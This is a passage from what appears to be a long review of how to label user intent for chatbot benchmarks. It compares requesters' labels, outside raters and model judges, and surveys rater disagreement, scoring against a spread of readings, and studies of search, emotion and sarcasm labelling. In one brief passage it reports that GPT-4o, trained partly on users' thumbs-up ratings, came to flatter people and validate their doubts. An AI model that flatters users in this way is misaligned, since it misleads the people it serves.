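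A system can also respond to more than what a request conveyed. A model that knows nothing about this manager could still learn how often people who type "make this shorter" want simpler text. Suppose, unlike in the earlier example, that 70 out of 100 do. Careful outsiders might still all choose "cut the length", because that is what "shorter" usually means. A model that had learned from requesters could simplify by default and satisfy 70 people instead of 30.

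If we assume that a competent reader knows these frequencies, the conveyed reading would be "simpler" after all, but outside raters would then need requesters' answers to find out what the words convey. A model can also recognise that it doesn't know which reading is right and ask, but an answer key with one conveyed reading per request can't reward asking.

The fairness argument also assumes that the rater sees what the model saw. That is getting harder to arrange because requests, as Thomas and colleagues note, can now refer implicitly to remembered facts or past interactions. A rater who saw only today's conversation could mark a reply wrong even though it was right given what the manager told the chatbot last week.

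### Accurate enough for which decision?

An outside rater can misread many requests and still be useful if the misreadings don't change what anyone does. In search evaluation, judges who disagree about many documents can still rank systems similarly. Thomas and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on validity, recommend testing an evaluation in a way that reflects its use. A company choosing between its current system and a replacement needs an evaluation that can detect small differences between them. Engineers debugging individual failures need each label to be right.

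Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide. The invented raters recognised most of the people who wanted fewer words, so they might be adequate for testing a change in how well a model trims text. They would be nearly useless for testing whether a model recognises people who want something simpler, because they miss 28 of the 40 who do.

The most extensive attempt to show that outsiders are accurate enough comes from Bing. Thomas and colleagues, all at Microsoft, wanted GPT-4 to do labelling that Bing had largely left to crowd workers. They first collected judgments from searchers, who marked results as good, neutral or bad at or close to the time of the search. These searchers included employees and contractors doing their ordinary searches and members of the public who gave feedback. Their judgments yielded about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other,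 covering about ten languages and fifty countries.

The researchers then chose the prompt whose labels agreed best with the searchers' preferences, and compared GPT-4 with three groups of human labellers:

| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 | 1/15 |
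| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 | 10 |

GPT-4 predicted searchers' preferences better than Microsoft's own employees did, at 1/160 of the cost. Thomas and colleagues also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the new labels gave about six months' worth of improvement in one step. This is impressive evidence that a model can be a better outside rater than people. But the accuracy figures are only relative, so they don't show how often GPT-4 matched the searchers, and even the best labeller could often be wrong. They also concern preferences between search results, which are easier to compare than the possible meanings of an open-ended request.

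A model can look better than it is if researchers pick the best of many prompts and then report its score on the same data. Thomas and colleagues checked for this on a public TREC collection. They chose the best of 32 prompts using half the documents and tested it on the other half. In all 1,000 random splits, the chosen prompt still beat the basic one. They describe no such check for the Bing figures, and the Bing prompt is private. Others can still use the general method, however. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024) used a reproduction called UMBRELA in a TREC evaluation and compared the results with fully manual judging.

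The TREC experiments also show that a capable model isn't necessarily an accurate judge. Across the 32 prompts, GPT-4's kappa with the people who had created the topics ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. When the researchers reworded one of the best prompts in 42 ways, keeping the task and documents the same, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do better. Bing therefore still needed searchers' judgments to choose a prompt, even though GPT-4 could then produce labels without them.

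GPT-4's labels could be good enough for choosing a search system, but using them to find the queries on which that system did worst would often have turned up the wrong ones. Ranking research groups by the quality of their systems gave almost the same order with GPT-4's labels as with the original TREC labels, scoring 0.97 on a common measure where 1 means identical rankings. The score was only 0.40 for ranking queries by difficulty.

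Both the TREC collection and Bing's test set included descriptions of what the searcher needed. Thomas and colleagues expect their labels to be less accurate for queries taken straight from a running system, which have no descriptions. This is a problem for the argument from scale, because messages in a chatbot log also lack descriptions. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) notes that modern test collections often omit them, which leaves judges free to interpret what a query was for.

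It is unclear how much accuracy falls without a description. On the TREC data, adding a short description raised kappa by only 0.01 on average, and a narrative of what should count as relevant raised it by 0.06. Thomas and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may already have had enough information about the topics. General knowledge would help much less with the building manager's request, which depends on who lives in her building.

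### What a disagreement between raters proves

Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between model and human judges, which critics often hold against the models, shows only that the two sources differ. The human labels may be the wrong ones, since crowd workers also have biases and take shortcuts. Thomas and colleagues regard a model as just another third-party judge, so they say nobody can call either source wrong without testing both against gold labels.

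Suppose crowd workers and a model label the same 100 requests, choosing between two readings, and disagree on 30. A researcher asks the 30 requesters what they meant, and 18 side with the model and 12 with the crowd workers. On the other 70 requests, the two sources are either both right or both wrong, so the model is six percentage points more accurate overall. The researcher needed only 30 requester labels to learn this. To find out whether the model is accurate enough to use, she also has to ask some of the other 70 requesters, because the model and the crowd workers may have made the same mistakes.

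This argument favours testing, and doesn't establish that model judges will pass. Thomas and colleagues accept that a researcher could reject them after showing that crowd workers better represent users' concerns. They report that, in their experience, models seem poor at evaluating medical text. They also describe a study in which models' overall results looked reasonable, but a close look at individual disagreements revealed that simple keyword matches were fooling them. A good average score against requesters could hide a similar weakness. (There is a separate worry about models grading systems that resemble them, which a comparison with crowd workers doesn't address.)

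The test also depends on what researchers ask the people with the need. Thomas and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained and evaluated partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users had real needs, but relying too heavily on their ratings contributed to a model that flattered people and validated their doubts. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, and an outside rater could predict that rating very accurately without knowing what the user had meant.

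Even if it asks the right question, a test of outside raters against requesters applies only to the kinds of people and requests it sampled. Thomas and colleagues warn that if gold labels leave out some real use of a system, researchers can't test whether their evaluation is valid for that use. Researchers working with old chatbot logs can't ask the original requesters what they meant, so they have to test the outside rater on other requesters whom someone could ask. If those requesters explain themselves more fully than the people in the logs did, the test will overstate the rater's accuracy on the logs.

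## The case for recording several readings

The cases for requesters and for outside raters both assume that every request in a benchmark should have one correct label. Some researchers reject this. They argue that an outsider who sees only "make this shorter" cannot recover a single correct label, so if six raters out of ten choose "cut the length" and four choose "make it simpler", the benchmark should record 60/40. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* argues that an instruction has no single correct response when it lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker intended.

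This view comes in two versions. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) distinguishes researchers who treat disagreement as a range of beliefs worth capturing from those who assume that one true label exists despite it. The first position is plausible for the conveyed reading, because words that divide competent readers may convey both meanings. The second fits the intent at asking better, since the building manager did want something in particular, and a recorded 60/40 split means only that outsiders couldn't tell what it was.

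### Why raters disagree

Disagreement between raters is worth recording if it reflects something about the request, but raters also disagree for unrelated reasons.

Missing context is the cause of rater disagreement that matters most for intent. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) uses the term "impossibility" for items that don't contain enough information to determine a label, however good the instructions are. If this is why raters disagree, they should agree more when given the context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this on underspecified queries from chatbot benchmarks. They had models write follow-up questions with answers, such as whether a user who asks "Is coffee good for you?" has hypertension, and showed these to evaluators who were comparing two replies.

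When only the evaluators saw the added context, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among model judges and by 3 to 5 points among people, though the increases among people weren't statistically significant. In another condition, the models writing the replies also saw the context, and people's preference switched from Gemini 1.5 Flash (49% to 40%) to GPT-4o (53% to 33%). But the replies had also changed, and when people judged the original replies with the context, they still preferred Gemini. The context was also invented, so the evaluators were agreeing about what an imaginary requester would want.

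Raters' backgrounds also affect how they read a request. Someone who teaches English to adults may think of "simpler" sooner than a newspaper editor would. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists demographics, emotional state and experience among the factors that can lead annotators to different but valid judgments. Such disagreement is informative about the request if the people who send such requests are as varied as the raters. If all the raters are editors, their disagreement mostly shows how editors read the request.

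Raters can prefer different replies even when they read the request the same way, so divided preferences are weak evidence of different readings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined cases where people disagreed about which of two chatbot replies was better. Each disagreement could have several causes. Underspecified prompts, where each reply addressed a different valid interpretation, contributed to 20% of the disagreements in one dataset and 22% in the other, while the length of the replies contributed to 38% and 44%.

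Labels can also overlap, so two raters can choose differently and both be right. In *Analyzing and Characterizing User Intent in Information-seeking Conversations*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2018) let crowd workers give each post on a Microsoft support forum as many of 12 intent labels as applied, and posts received 1.83 labels on average. With one label per post, many of those combinations would have turned into disagreements. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their apparent disagreements, and once they had corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as simultaneously correct, agreement was at least 72% for every question. The building manager could likewise want a notice that is both shorter and simpler. Two labels would then describe what she wanted more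 fully, and wouldn't mean that her request was ambiguous.

When instructions are vague, raters can disagree for reasons unrelated to the request. If nobody tells them whether "intent" means the task or the purpose behind it, one will write "shorten a text" and another "inform tenants". Carelessness also causes disagreement of this kind, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to detect it. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. In a second round, they said whether they still accepted their own explanations. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it stood by their explanation. This catches slips, but it misses the errors of a rater who has firmly misunderstood the task, because that rater will still accept their own explanation.

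The rating form can produce a split by itself. A rater who finds both readings reasonable but may tick only one has to choose somehow, and the choice looks like a preference. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, write the observed split as

O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the share of raters who, when paying attention, would endorse each combination of options (only A, only B, or both). E describes the slips that change what they endorse, and F describes how they choose when they endorse more than one option and have to pick.

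Suppose raters must choose between readings A and B, and nobody makes a mistake. Half consider only A reasonable, while the other half consider both reasonable but pick B four times out of five. A then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the answers, and the benchmark records a 60/40 split, although every rater considers A reasonable. If raters could tick every reasonable reading, giving what Guerdan and colleagues call a "response set", the results would show that all of them accept A and half also accept B. The published version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Model judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. These judges rate a system's outputs, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes about intent.

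### When people and models split on the same texts

If most disagreement came from carelessness, different groups of raters would have little reason to split on the same items. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared three groups on texts from 14 published political science studies: 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors, who are PhD students trained in political science but not specialists in all 14 topics. Everyone worked alone from the same written instructions, or codebook, and answered a yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it used moral rhetoric. The students and models coded 100 texts per study, and each crowd worker coded 20 from one study.

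The students' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two raters), ranged from 0.87 on negative campaigning to −0.02 on emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where they agreed more, the students averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

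The disagreements also fell on the same texts. In the first group of tasks, models matched one student's label about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other and 66% when they disagreed; in the second group, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed more among themselves on texts that split the students. The researchers measured this disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly, and it rose from 0.075 to 0.250 in the first group and from 0.085 to 0.239 in the second. Crowd workers were more divided on these texts too, although they agreed with the students less than the models did.

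Carelessness alone is unlikely to have produced this pattern, but the texts weren't necessarily ambiguous. Everyone used the same codebook, so an unclear codebook could also have caused it. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had developed the new rules and already seen the texts, which gave them an advantage the second time. But most of the recent models also agreed more with the students after the rewrite, without that advantage.

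A researcher who finds a 60/40 split over intent should therefore check the instructions first. But raters can't learn about the manager's tenants from any codebook. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while lowering validity.

For texts that remain ambiguous, they propose reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text as "no" for the lower bound and as "yes" for the upper one. The invented raters from earlier both said "simpler" on 15 requests out of 100 and split on 10. If only the splits count as ambiguous, the estimated share of requesters who wanted something simpler is between 15% and 25%. The true figure, 40%, falls outside this range because the basic method assumes that labels on unambiguous texts are correct, and these raters often agreed on the wrong reading.

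Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another classification is defensible. All 100 of these requests meet that test, so the range would become 0% to 100%. That range accurately reflects what a reader can learn from the wording alone, and only the requesters could narrow it.

### What majority votes and deletions remove

Most benchmarks don't report a range or a spread. They take a majority vote, or they delete the items on which raters disagree.

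A majority label doesn't show how many raters agreed with it. In *SERUM* (2026), Phu, de Langis and colleagues had a model infer what people in first-person videos were doing and what they intended, then asked five colleagues whether 180 of its labels were accurate. The majority accepted 88.3% of the labels, but individual raters accepted between 76.1% and 92.8%, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.40. A label that three of the five accepted counts the same in the 88.3% as one that all five accepted. Readers can see that the raters differed because Phu and colleagues published the individual figures, but they can't see this in a benchmark that releases only the majority labels.

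Deleting requests that annotators disagree on changes what a benchmark contains. In *Predicting User Intent from Search Queries Using Both CNNs and RNNs*, Pîrvu, Anghel and colleagues (2018) built two test sets from search queries that three annotators had labelled as informational, transactional (the searcher wants to buy, sell or rent something) or navigational (the searcher wants to reach a place or website). The larger set has 1,197 queries on which at least two annotators agreed, and the smaller has the 696 on which all three agreed.

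The query "Banking for you" is in neither set. One annotator called it transactional, another navigational and the third informational. Each is a sensible guess, since the searcher might have wanted to open an account, find a bank's website or read about banking. Pîrvu and colleagues describe their procedure as a way to reduce bias through a vote, in which only labels that annotators agree on count as reliable. But a search company that relied on either set would learn nothing about how its system handles such queries.

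Some queries were left out of the smaller set because the annotators had different instructions. Two could give a query several labels, while the third had to pick the most relevant one. If the first two both labelled a query transactional and navigational, the three could never be unanimous. "New homes for sale bournemouth" was excluded for this reason, although the third annotator also called it transactional.

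Models usually scored higher on the set without disputed queries. One network was right on 74.1% of the larger set and 79.0% of the smaller one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the larger set allows several labels per query, but deleting disputed queries should make a test easier.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless defend a form of deletion. They found that a model judge picked a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (74%) as when people agreed (73%). They then looked at the 50 prompts that their own model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark built from real chatbot requests. Six of these were underspecified prompts on which one of the competing models asked the user for clarification, and the model that asked lost in five of the six. They conclude that general benchmarks scored by model judges should keep only prompts on which people largely agree.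 This is reasonable if judges can only pick a winner, because it avoids penalizing models for asking sensible questions. But it would remove the requests that a benchmark for inferring intent most needs. Moving those requests to a separate set with different scoring would keep them without penalizing the models unfairly.

### Scoring against a spread

To score a model against a spread of readings, the researcher needs the model's probability for each reading. Chatbots normally act on just one, so the researcher has to ask for probabilities or sample many replies and count how often each reading occurs.

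*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, used cross-entropy as its main measure:

cross-entropy = −Σ q ln(p)

Here q is the share of raters who chose a reading, p is the probability the model assigned to that reading, and the sum runs over all the readings. A lower score is better. Other studies use simpler distances. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), from a later edition of the competition, describes one based on the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between p and q. The soft Brier score in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) adds up the squared differences.

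If raters split 60/40, two models that both favour the majority reading score as follows:

| Measure | Model answers 60/40 | Model answers 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the majority label | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Manhattan distance | 0 | 0.6 |
| Soft Brier score | 0 | 0.18 |

Scoring against the majority label doesn't distinguish these models, while the other measures penalise the second for overconfidence. The best possible cross-entropy is 0.67 on this request but 0 on one where raters are unanimous, so averages from benchmarks with different amounts of disagreement aren't comparable.

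Measuring the spread of readings also takes more raters than most studies have. If 60% of all possible raters would choose reading A and 40% reading B, three raters drawn at random will all agree 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). With five raters, this falls to about 9%.

### The requester meant one thing

The main objection to recording several readings is that a request has one author, who usually had one thing in mind. Someone might type "make this shorter" because the text has to fit on one side of a sheet of paper, and would be happy with smaller type. If raters split 60/40 between fewer words and simpler words, a model that reproduces their split exactly gets the best possible score while giving no probability to what the requester wanted. Adding raters won't help if none of them thinks of fitting the text on the page.

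Even when raters name all the right readings, they may not choose them in the same proportions as the requesters. In the invented example from earlier, raters chose "length" 80% of the time, but only 60% of requesters meant it. Scored against the raters' proportions, where lower is better, a model that answered 60/40 would get 0.59 and a model that answered 80/20 would get 0.50. The benchmark would therefore rank the second model higher, even though the first matches the requesters.

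Defenders of the spread can reply that its purpose is to show when a request is ambiguous, and therefore when a system should ask, rather than to reveal what this requester wanted. Suppose that acting on the wrong reading causes the user one unit of annoyance and answering a question causes 0.2. If raters split 60/40, guessing the likelier reading causes 0.4 units on average, so the system should ask. If they split 90/10, guessing causes only 0.1, so it should go ahead. Recording just the majority label, "length", in both cases would hide this difference. And if the question is open enough ("What do you need it for?"), the person with the sheet of paper can supply the reading that no rater thought of.

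This reply is persuasive, but it depends on raters being divided when requesters are. When raters confidently agree on the wrong reading, their labels show no disagreement that could prompt the system to ask the user for clarification.

One remedy is to ask raters directly whether a request is ambiguous, since people who can't tell what somebody meant may still see that something is missing. In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two of the authors independently classified 80 queries as clear or ambiguous and disagreed on only four. For the 20 queries from the ambiguous category, their clarifying questions identified the same ambiguity and offered the same options. Coauthors probably share an idea of what counts as ambiguous, so crowd workers might agree less.

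A benchmark can also list the possible readings without claiming to know how common each one is. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) does this with questions people typed into Google. Of these, 58.5% were ambiguous, with three readings on average. The paper treats each reading as the intent of a different user, so a researcher can check whether the system would end up serving each user.

Whichever method a benchmark uses, it has to give credit for asking clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely asked them, even though they could recognise ambiguity. A benchmark that marks questions down gives developers little reason to change this. When Zhang and colleagues had a model judge score replies to underspecified prompts out of 10, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 and those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48.

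*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) takes the approach of covering several interpretations, which is sometimes better than asking the user a question. The building manager could compare a shorter notice and a simpler one in a minute, but if she had pasted in a 50-page report, she would probably rather answer a question.

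## How often outside raters miss what the requester meant

Every source of labels except the requester relies on outsiders reading requests correctly. To find out how often they do, a researcher needs two labels for the same text, one from the person who wrote it and one from somebody who didn't. Studies of web search have done this for intent itself. Other studies did it for emotion, sarcasm or preference, which are close enough to intent to be informative, though none of them gives a miss rate for chatbot requests. (Ma and colleagues did question real chatbot users, but mostly about their feelings.)

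### Web searches

Verberne and colleagues started with the 605 queries that 11 academics had labelled for themselves. Four of the researchers then filled in the same form for those queries, and at least two of them labelled each one. The table gives the average kappa between two outside raters, and between an outside rater and the searcher.

| What the label records | Raters with each other | Raters with searchers |
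|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| How far the search depends on location | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Kind of result wanted (text, image, video, map) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How far the search depends on time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| How much the source's authority matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Purpose (find information, reach a site, do something there) | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| How specific the goal is | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Verberne and colleagues require a kappa above 0.4 to call a label valid, and only topic and location meet that threshold. The words of a query usually indicate both. The result for topic is more impressive because raters had 17 topics to choose from. Location is easier to judge because anyone who searches for a restaurant probably wants one within reach.

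The kappa of 0.09 for purpose is the most worrying result, because it is close to what guessing would produce and these three categories are the standard way to classify search intent. Pîrvu and colleagues' annotators used them too. Andrei Broder, who proposed the categories in 2002, classified 1,000 queries by hand and then warned that inferring intent from a query is "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

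Raters also struggled to guess what kind of result a searcher wanted. One searcher typed "photosynthesis" and wanted pictures, which nobody could tell from the word. Raters' agreement is most misleading on time, where they agreed with each other but not with the searchers. They disagreed with each other about the authority of the source, which would at least warn a researcher not to use those labels.

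Some of the low figures may reflect how agreement was measured. Four of the seven dimensions use four-point scales, and standard kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, so two people with the same idea of what a searcher wanted can still count as disagreeing. But agreement was comparatively high on location, which used such a scale, and low on purpose, which used plain categories. The raters had designed the form and worked with the searchers, so strangers would probably have done no better. However, chatbot requests tend to be longer than search queries, which should help outside raters.

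A similar comparison with members of the public produced even less agreement. *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries* (Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach, 2012) used 49,919 queries from T-Online, a large German search portal. Two crowd workers could mark each query as navigational, transactional, commercial or local, in any combination, and a query with no mark counted as informational. For just over a week, the portal then showed a survey link to anyone who typed one of those queries, and 549 people answered questions about what they wanted.

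The workers and the searchers chose exactly the same labels for only 11% of the queries. The workers thought at least 68% of the queries were navigational, meaning aimed at a particular website, but only 35% of the searchers said they had one in mind. The two groups matched on 85% of queries for the local label, 62% for transactional, 60% for commercial and 45% for navigational. Chance could explain the 85%, because fewer than one query in ten was local by either group's count. If the figure includes queries that both groups considered non-local, people labelling at random in those proportions would match 85% to 90% of the time.

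Not all of these mismatches were the workers' fault. They labelled the words of a query rather than a particular person's search, and people enter the same words for different reasons. Seventy-five queries came up more than once in the survey, and the people who entered them agreed completely on the type for only seven, so no single label could have matched every searcher's answer for any of the other 68.

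The searchers' answers also looked unreliable. Some people who had typed a web address such as "Facebook.com" didn't say they were looking for a particular site, and others described how they search in general. Lewandowski and colleagues found at least one such warning sign for 76% of the queries. When they ignored the free-text answers and kept the 260 queries that passed the other checks, the groups came closer, with 56% of searchers and 63% of workers calling the query navigational. But this is partly circular, because removing searchers whose answers looked wrong to an outsider was bound to increase agreement with outsiders. The 11% is therefore a poor guide to how often outsiders misread a search, and Lewandowski and colleagues were satisfied with neither set of labels.

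### Emotion and sarcasm

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* compares outsiders with authors on longer texts. 123 people in the United States uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own social media posts and ticked every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each screenshot. Three of them shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. A majority vote within each group decided its labels.

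| Raters | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Precision is the share of the raters' ticks that the author also made, and recall is the share of the author's ticks that the raters also made. The table shows the average of each across all the emotions. Kappa between the raters and the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

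The models did best, but their precision was no higher than that of the raters who resembled the author. They found more of the authors' emotions because they chose more labels. They also labeled only 0.1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. Merging the 28 labels into seven broad ones raised every group's score, but the scores stayed low enough to show that raters' errors went beyond confusing similar emotions such as joy and excitement.

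Choosing raters who resemble the author helped only a little. Telling the models the author's age group, gender and race helped even less, leaving their median F1 at 0.40.

Outside raters matched the author's label almost perfectly when the post named the emotion, for example with "happy" for joy or "thank you" for gratitude. They did badly on posts such as one introducing a pet dove, where the author's labels were love, excitement and optimism. They also struggled with Reddit comments shown without the surrounding discussion, and with emotional-sounding posts that the author considered neutral.

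The writers' own labels have problems too. Some posts were months old when their writers labeled them, and the researchers judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the post. The researchers kept those labels because nobody can check what a writer felt. There are too few of them to account for the gap.

A bigger limitation is that these scores measure how well outsiders identify emotions rather than intent. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help has more reason to make themselves understood than somebody who posts a picture of a dove, who doesn't need readers to work out which of 27 emotions they feel. Outsiders should therefore do better on requests than these scores suggest, at least when the requester realises what needs explaining.

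Sarcasm is a closer comparison, because a sarcastic writer means something by the remark and often hopes readers will catch it. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019), by Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy, distinguishes *intended* sarcasm, where the author considers the remark sarcastic, from *perceived* sarcasm, where a reader does. In *iSarcasm* (2019), Oprea and Magdy then measured how much the two differ. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, all posted at least two days earlier. The users had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to say the same thing plainly. A linguist removed tweets with unclear explanations.

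For the test set, three outside raters labelled each tweet and the majority decided:

| | Raters: sarcastic | Raters: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 |

The raters missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they labeled sarcastic were not. They labeled 83% of all the tweets correctly, but someone who labeled every tweet "not sarcastic" would have got 81% right.

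In one published example, a tweet thanks someone for being so entertaining at book signings in Edinburgh and says that the writer made their flight. The writer explained that the author at the signing had accused them of lying about flying straight to Singapore afterwards. A rater who wasn't there could easily take the thanks as sincere.

These counts also qualify the lesson about agreement from web search, because a majority label can be better than low agreement between raters suggests. The three raters agreed with each other only modestly, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.39, but the kappa between their majority label and the authors' labels, calculated from the table, is about 0.51. If raters make different mistakes, voting cancels many of them out. It helps much less when they make the same mistake, as the web search raters seem to have done when judging whether a search depended on time.

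Oprea and Magdy also looked at an older dataset of tweets, some of which the writers had tagged with #sarcasm or #sarcastic. Annotators who saw the tweets without these tags called 58% of the tagged ones non-sarcastic. That figure probably overstates how often readers miss sarcasm. People may add a tag because the joke would otherwise go unnoticed, and some use it when complaining about sarcasm. The survey avoids the second problem, but its writers chose their own examples and the linguist discarded the most puzzling ones, so readers may miss more sarcasm in ordinary tweets than they did in the survey.

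### Users' votes on chatbot replies

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is the largest source of requesters' judgments of chatbots. A visitor writes a prompt, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The voter is the requester, but the vote records a preference, which may have nothing to do with how either model interpreted the prompt.

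*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper presenting the site, reports how outside raters checked these votes. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom the paper calls experts, rejudged 160 randomly chosen comparisons without knowing which models had written the replies. They looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

| Models compared | Users and expert 1 | Users and expert 2 | The two experts |
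|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

*Chatbot Arena* attributes the gap between users and experts mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. That is plausible for factual questions, since the students looked things up and many users presumably didn't. But the students couldn't recognise a vote that was right for a reason the prompt didn't mention. If the building manager had voted for a simple notice over a short one, a student who saw only "make this shorter" might have thought her vote was careless.

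Raw agreement percentages are also a weak measure here, because everyone usually preferred the same model. Users chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 in 81% of the comparisons, and the first expert did so in 89%. Leaving ties aside, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time. The users and the expert agreed 72.8% of the time, which is hardly evidence that they were responding to the same qualities.

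Later checks on similar sites are more convincing. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), users compare programs that models have written. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations. One agreed with the users on 80.4% of them and the other on 86.0%. Their kappas with the users were 0.61 and 0.72, and their kappa with each other was 0.67. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, users and experts agreed on 72% of comparisons when ties were left out, and experts agreed with each other on 77%.

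On these sites, experts disagree with users about as much as they disagree with each other. That favors outside raters, but these users' requests may have left unusually little for raters to miss. According to *Chatbot Arena*, the site's users are probably mainly hobbyists and researchers who want to try out models. Someone who asks for a poem just to see which model writes a better one has no important detail to leave out, as the manager did with the tenants.

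The remaining disagreements are also hard to interpret. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that careless votes often look the same as real differences in taste, and suggests asking voters for written reasons to discourage careless voting. Those reasons could also show when a user and an expert understood the prompt differently.

### Grading a reply without knowing who asked

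An outside rater can understand a request and still misjudge the reply because they don't know who asked. Suppose someone wants to get in shape for an event and the chatbot suggests eating a little less. That advice is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but may be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

*Safe for Whom?*, which Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, tested how much facts about the user change a grade, using health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model judge, OpenAI's o3, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and again for invented users whose profiles came from people with professional experience in health care or finance.

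For highly vulnerable users, the average score fell from about 5 ("safe") without the profile to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. For users with few vulnerabilities, scores were slightly higher with the profile. If the scores given with the profile are right, the judge without it was much too lenient about highly vulnerable users and a little too strict about those with few vulnerabilities.

However, Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare the judge with human experts, so nobody has shown that the informed scores are right. The highly vulnerable users had several serious risks at once, and the researchers told the judge to consider how safe the reply was for that person, so a drop in scores was almost certain. They acknowledge that the size of the drop depends on the judge and its instructions. The users were also invented, and the experiment measured the safety of advice, so it gives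 no miss rate for intent. It does show that a judge can grade the same reply very differently when it is given details about the user.

Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt, as a defender of the conveyed reading might say users should do themselves. With five facts, the informed score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but it was still about a point below the uninformed score.

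Kempermann and colleagues asked people which facts they would be most likely to mention. On average, 4.5 of their top five for health and 3.75 for finance were also on the professionals' list of the most relevant facts, so the users' choice of facts wasn't the main problem. However, people made these predictions while looking at a list, and they may mention less when they are actually typing a question.

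### Why outsiders misread people

Experiments on conversation suggest that outsiders would be at a disadvantage even if they had every word, so missing facts may not be the only explanation. In Schober and Clark's 1989 experiments, a director told a matcher how to arrange twelve abstract shapes in a set order, and the pair repeated the task several times with the same shapes. An overhearer, who could listen but not speak, tried to do the same task as the matcher. Overhearers understood the director less well than matchers did. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), in *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback*, cite this as evidence that people understand a speaker better when they can respond.

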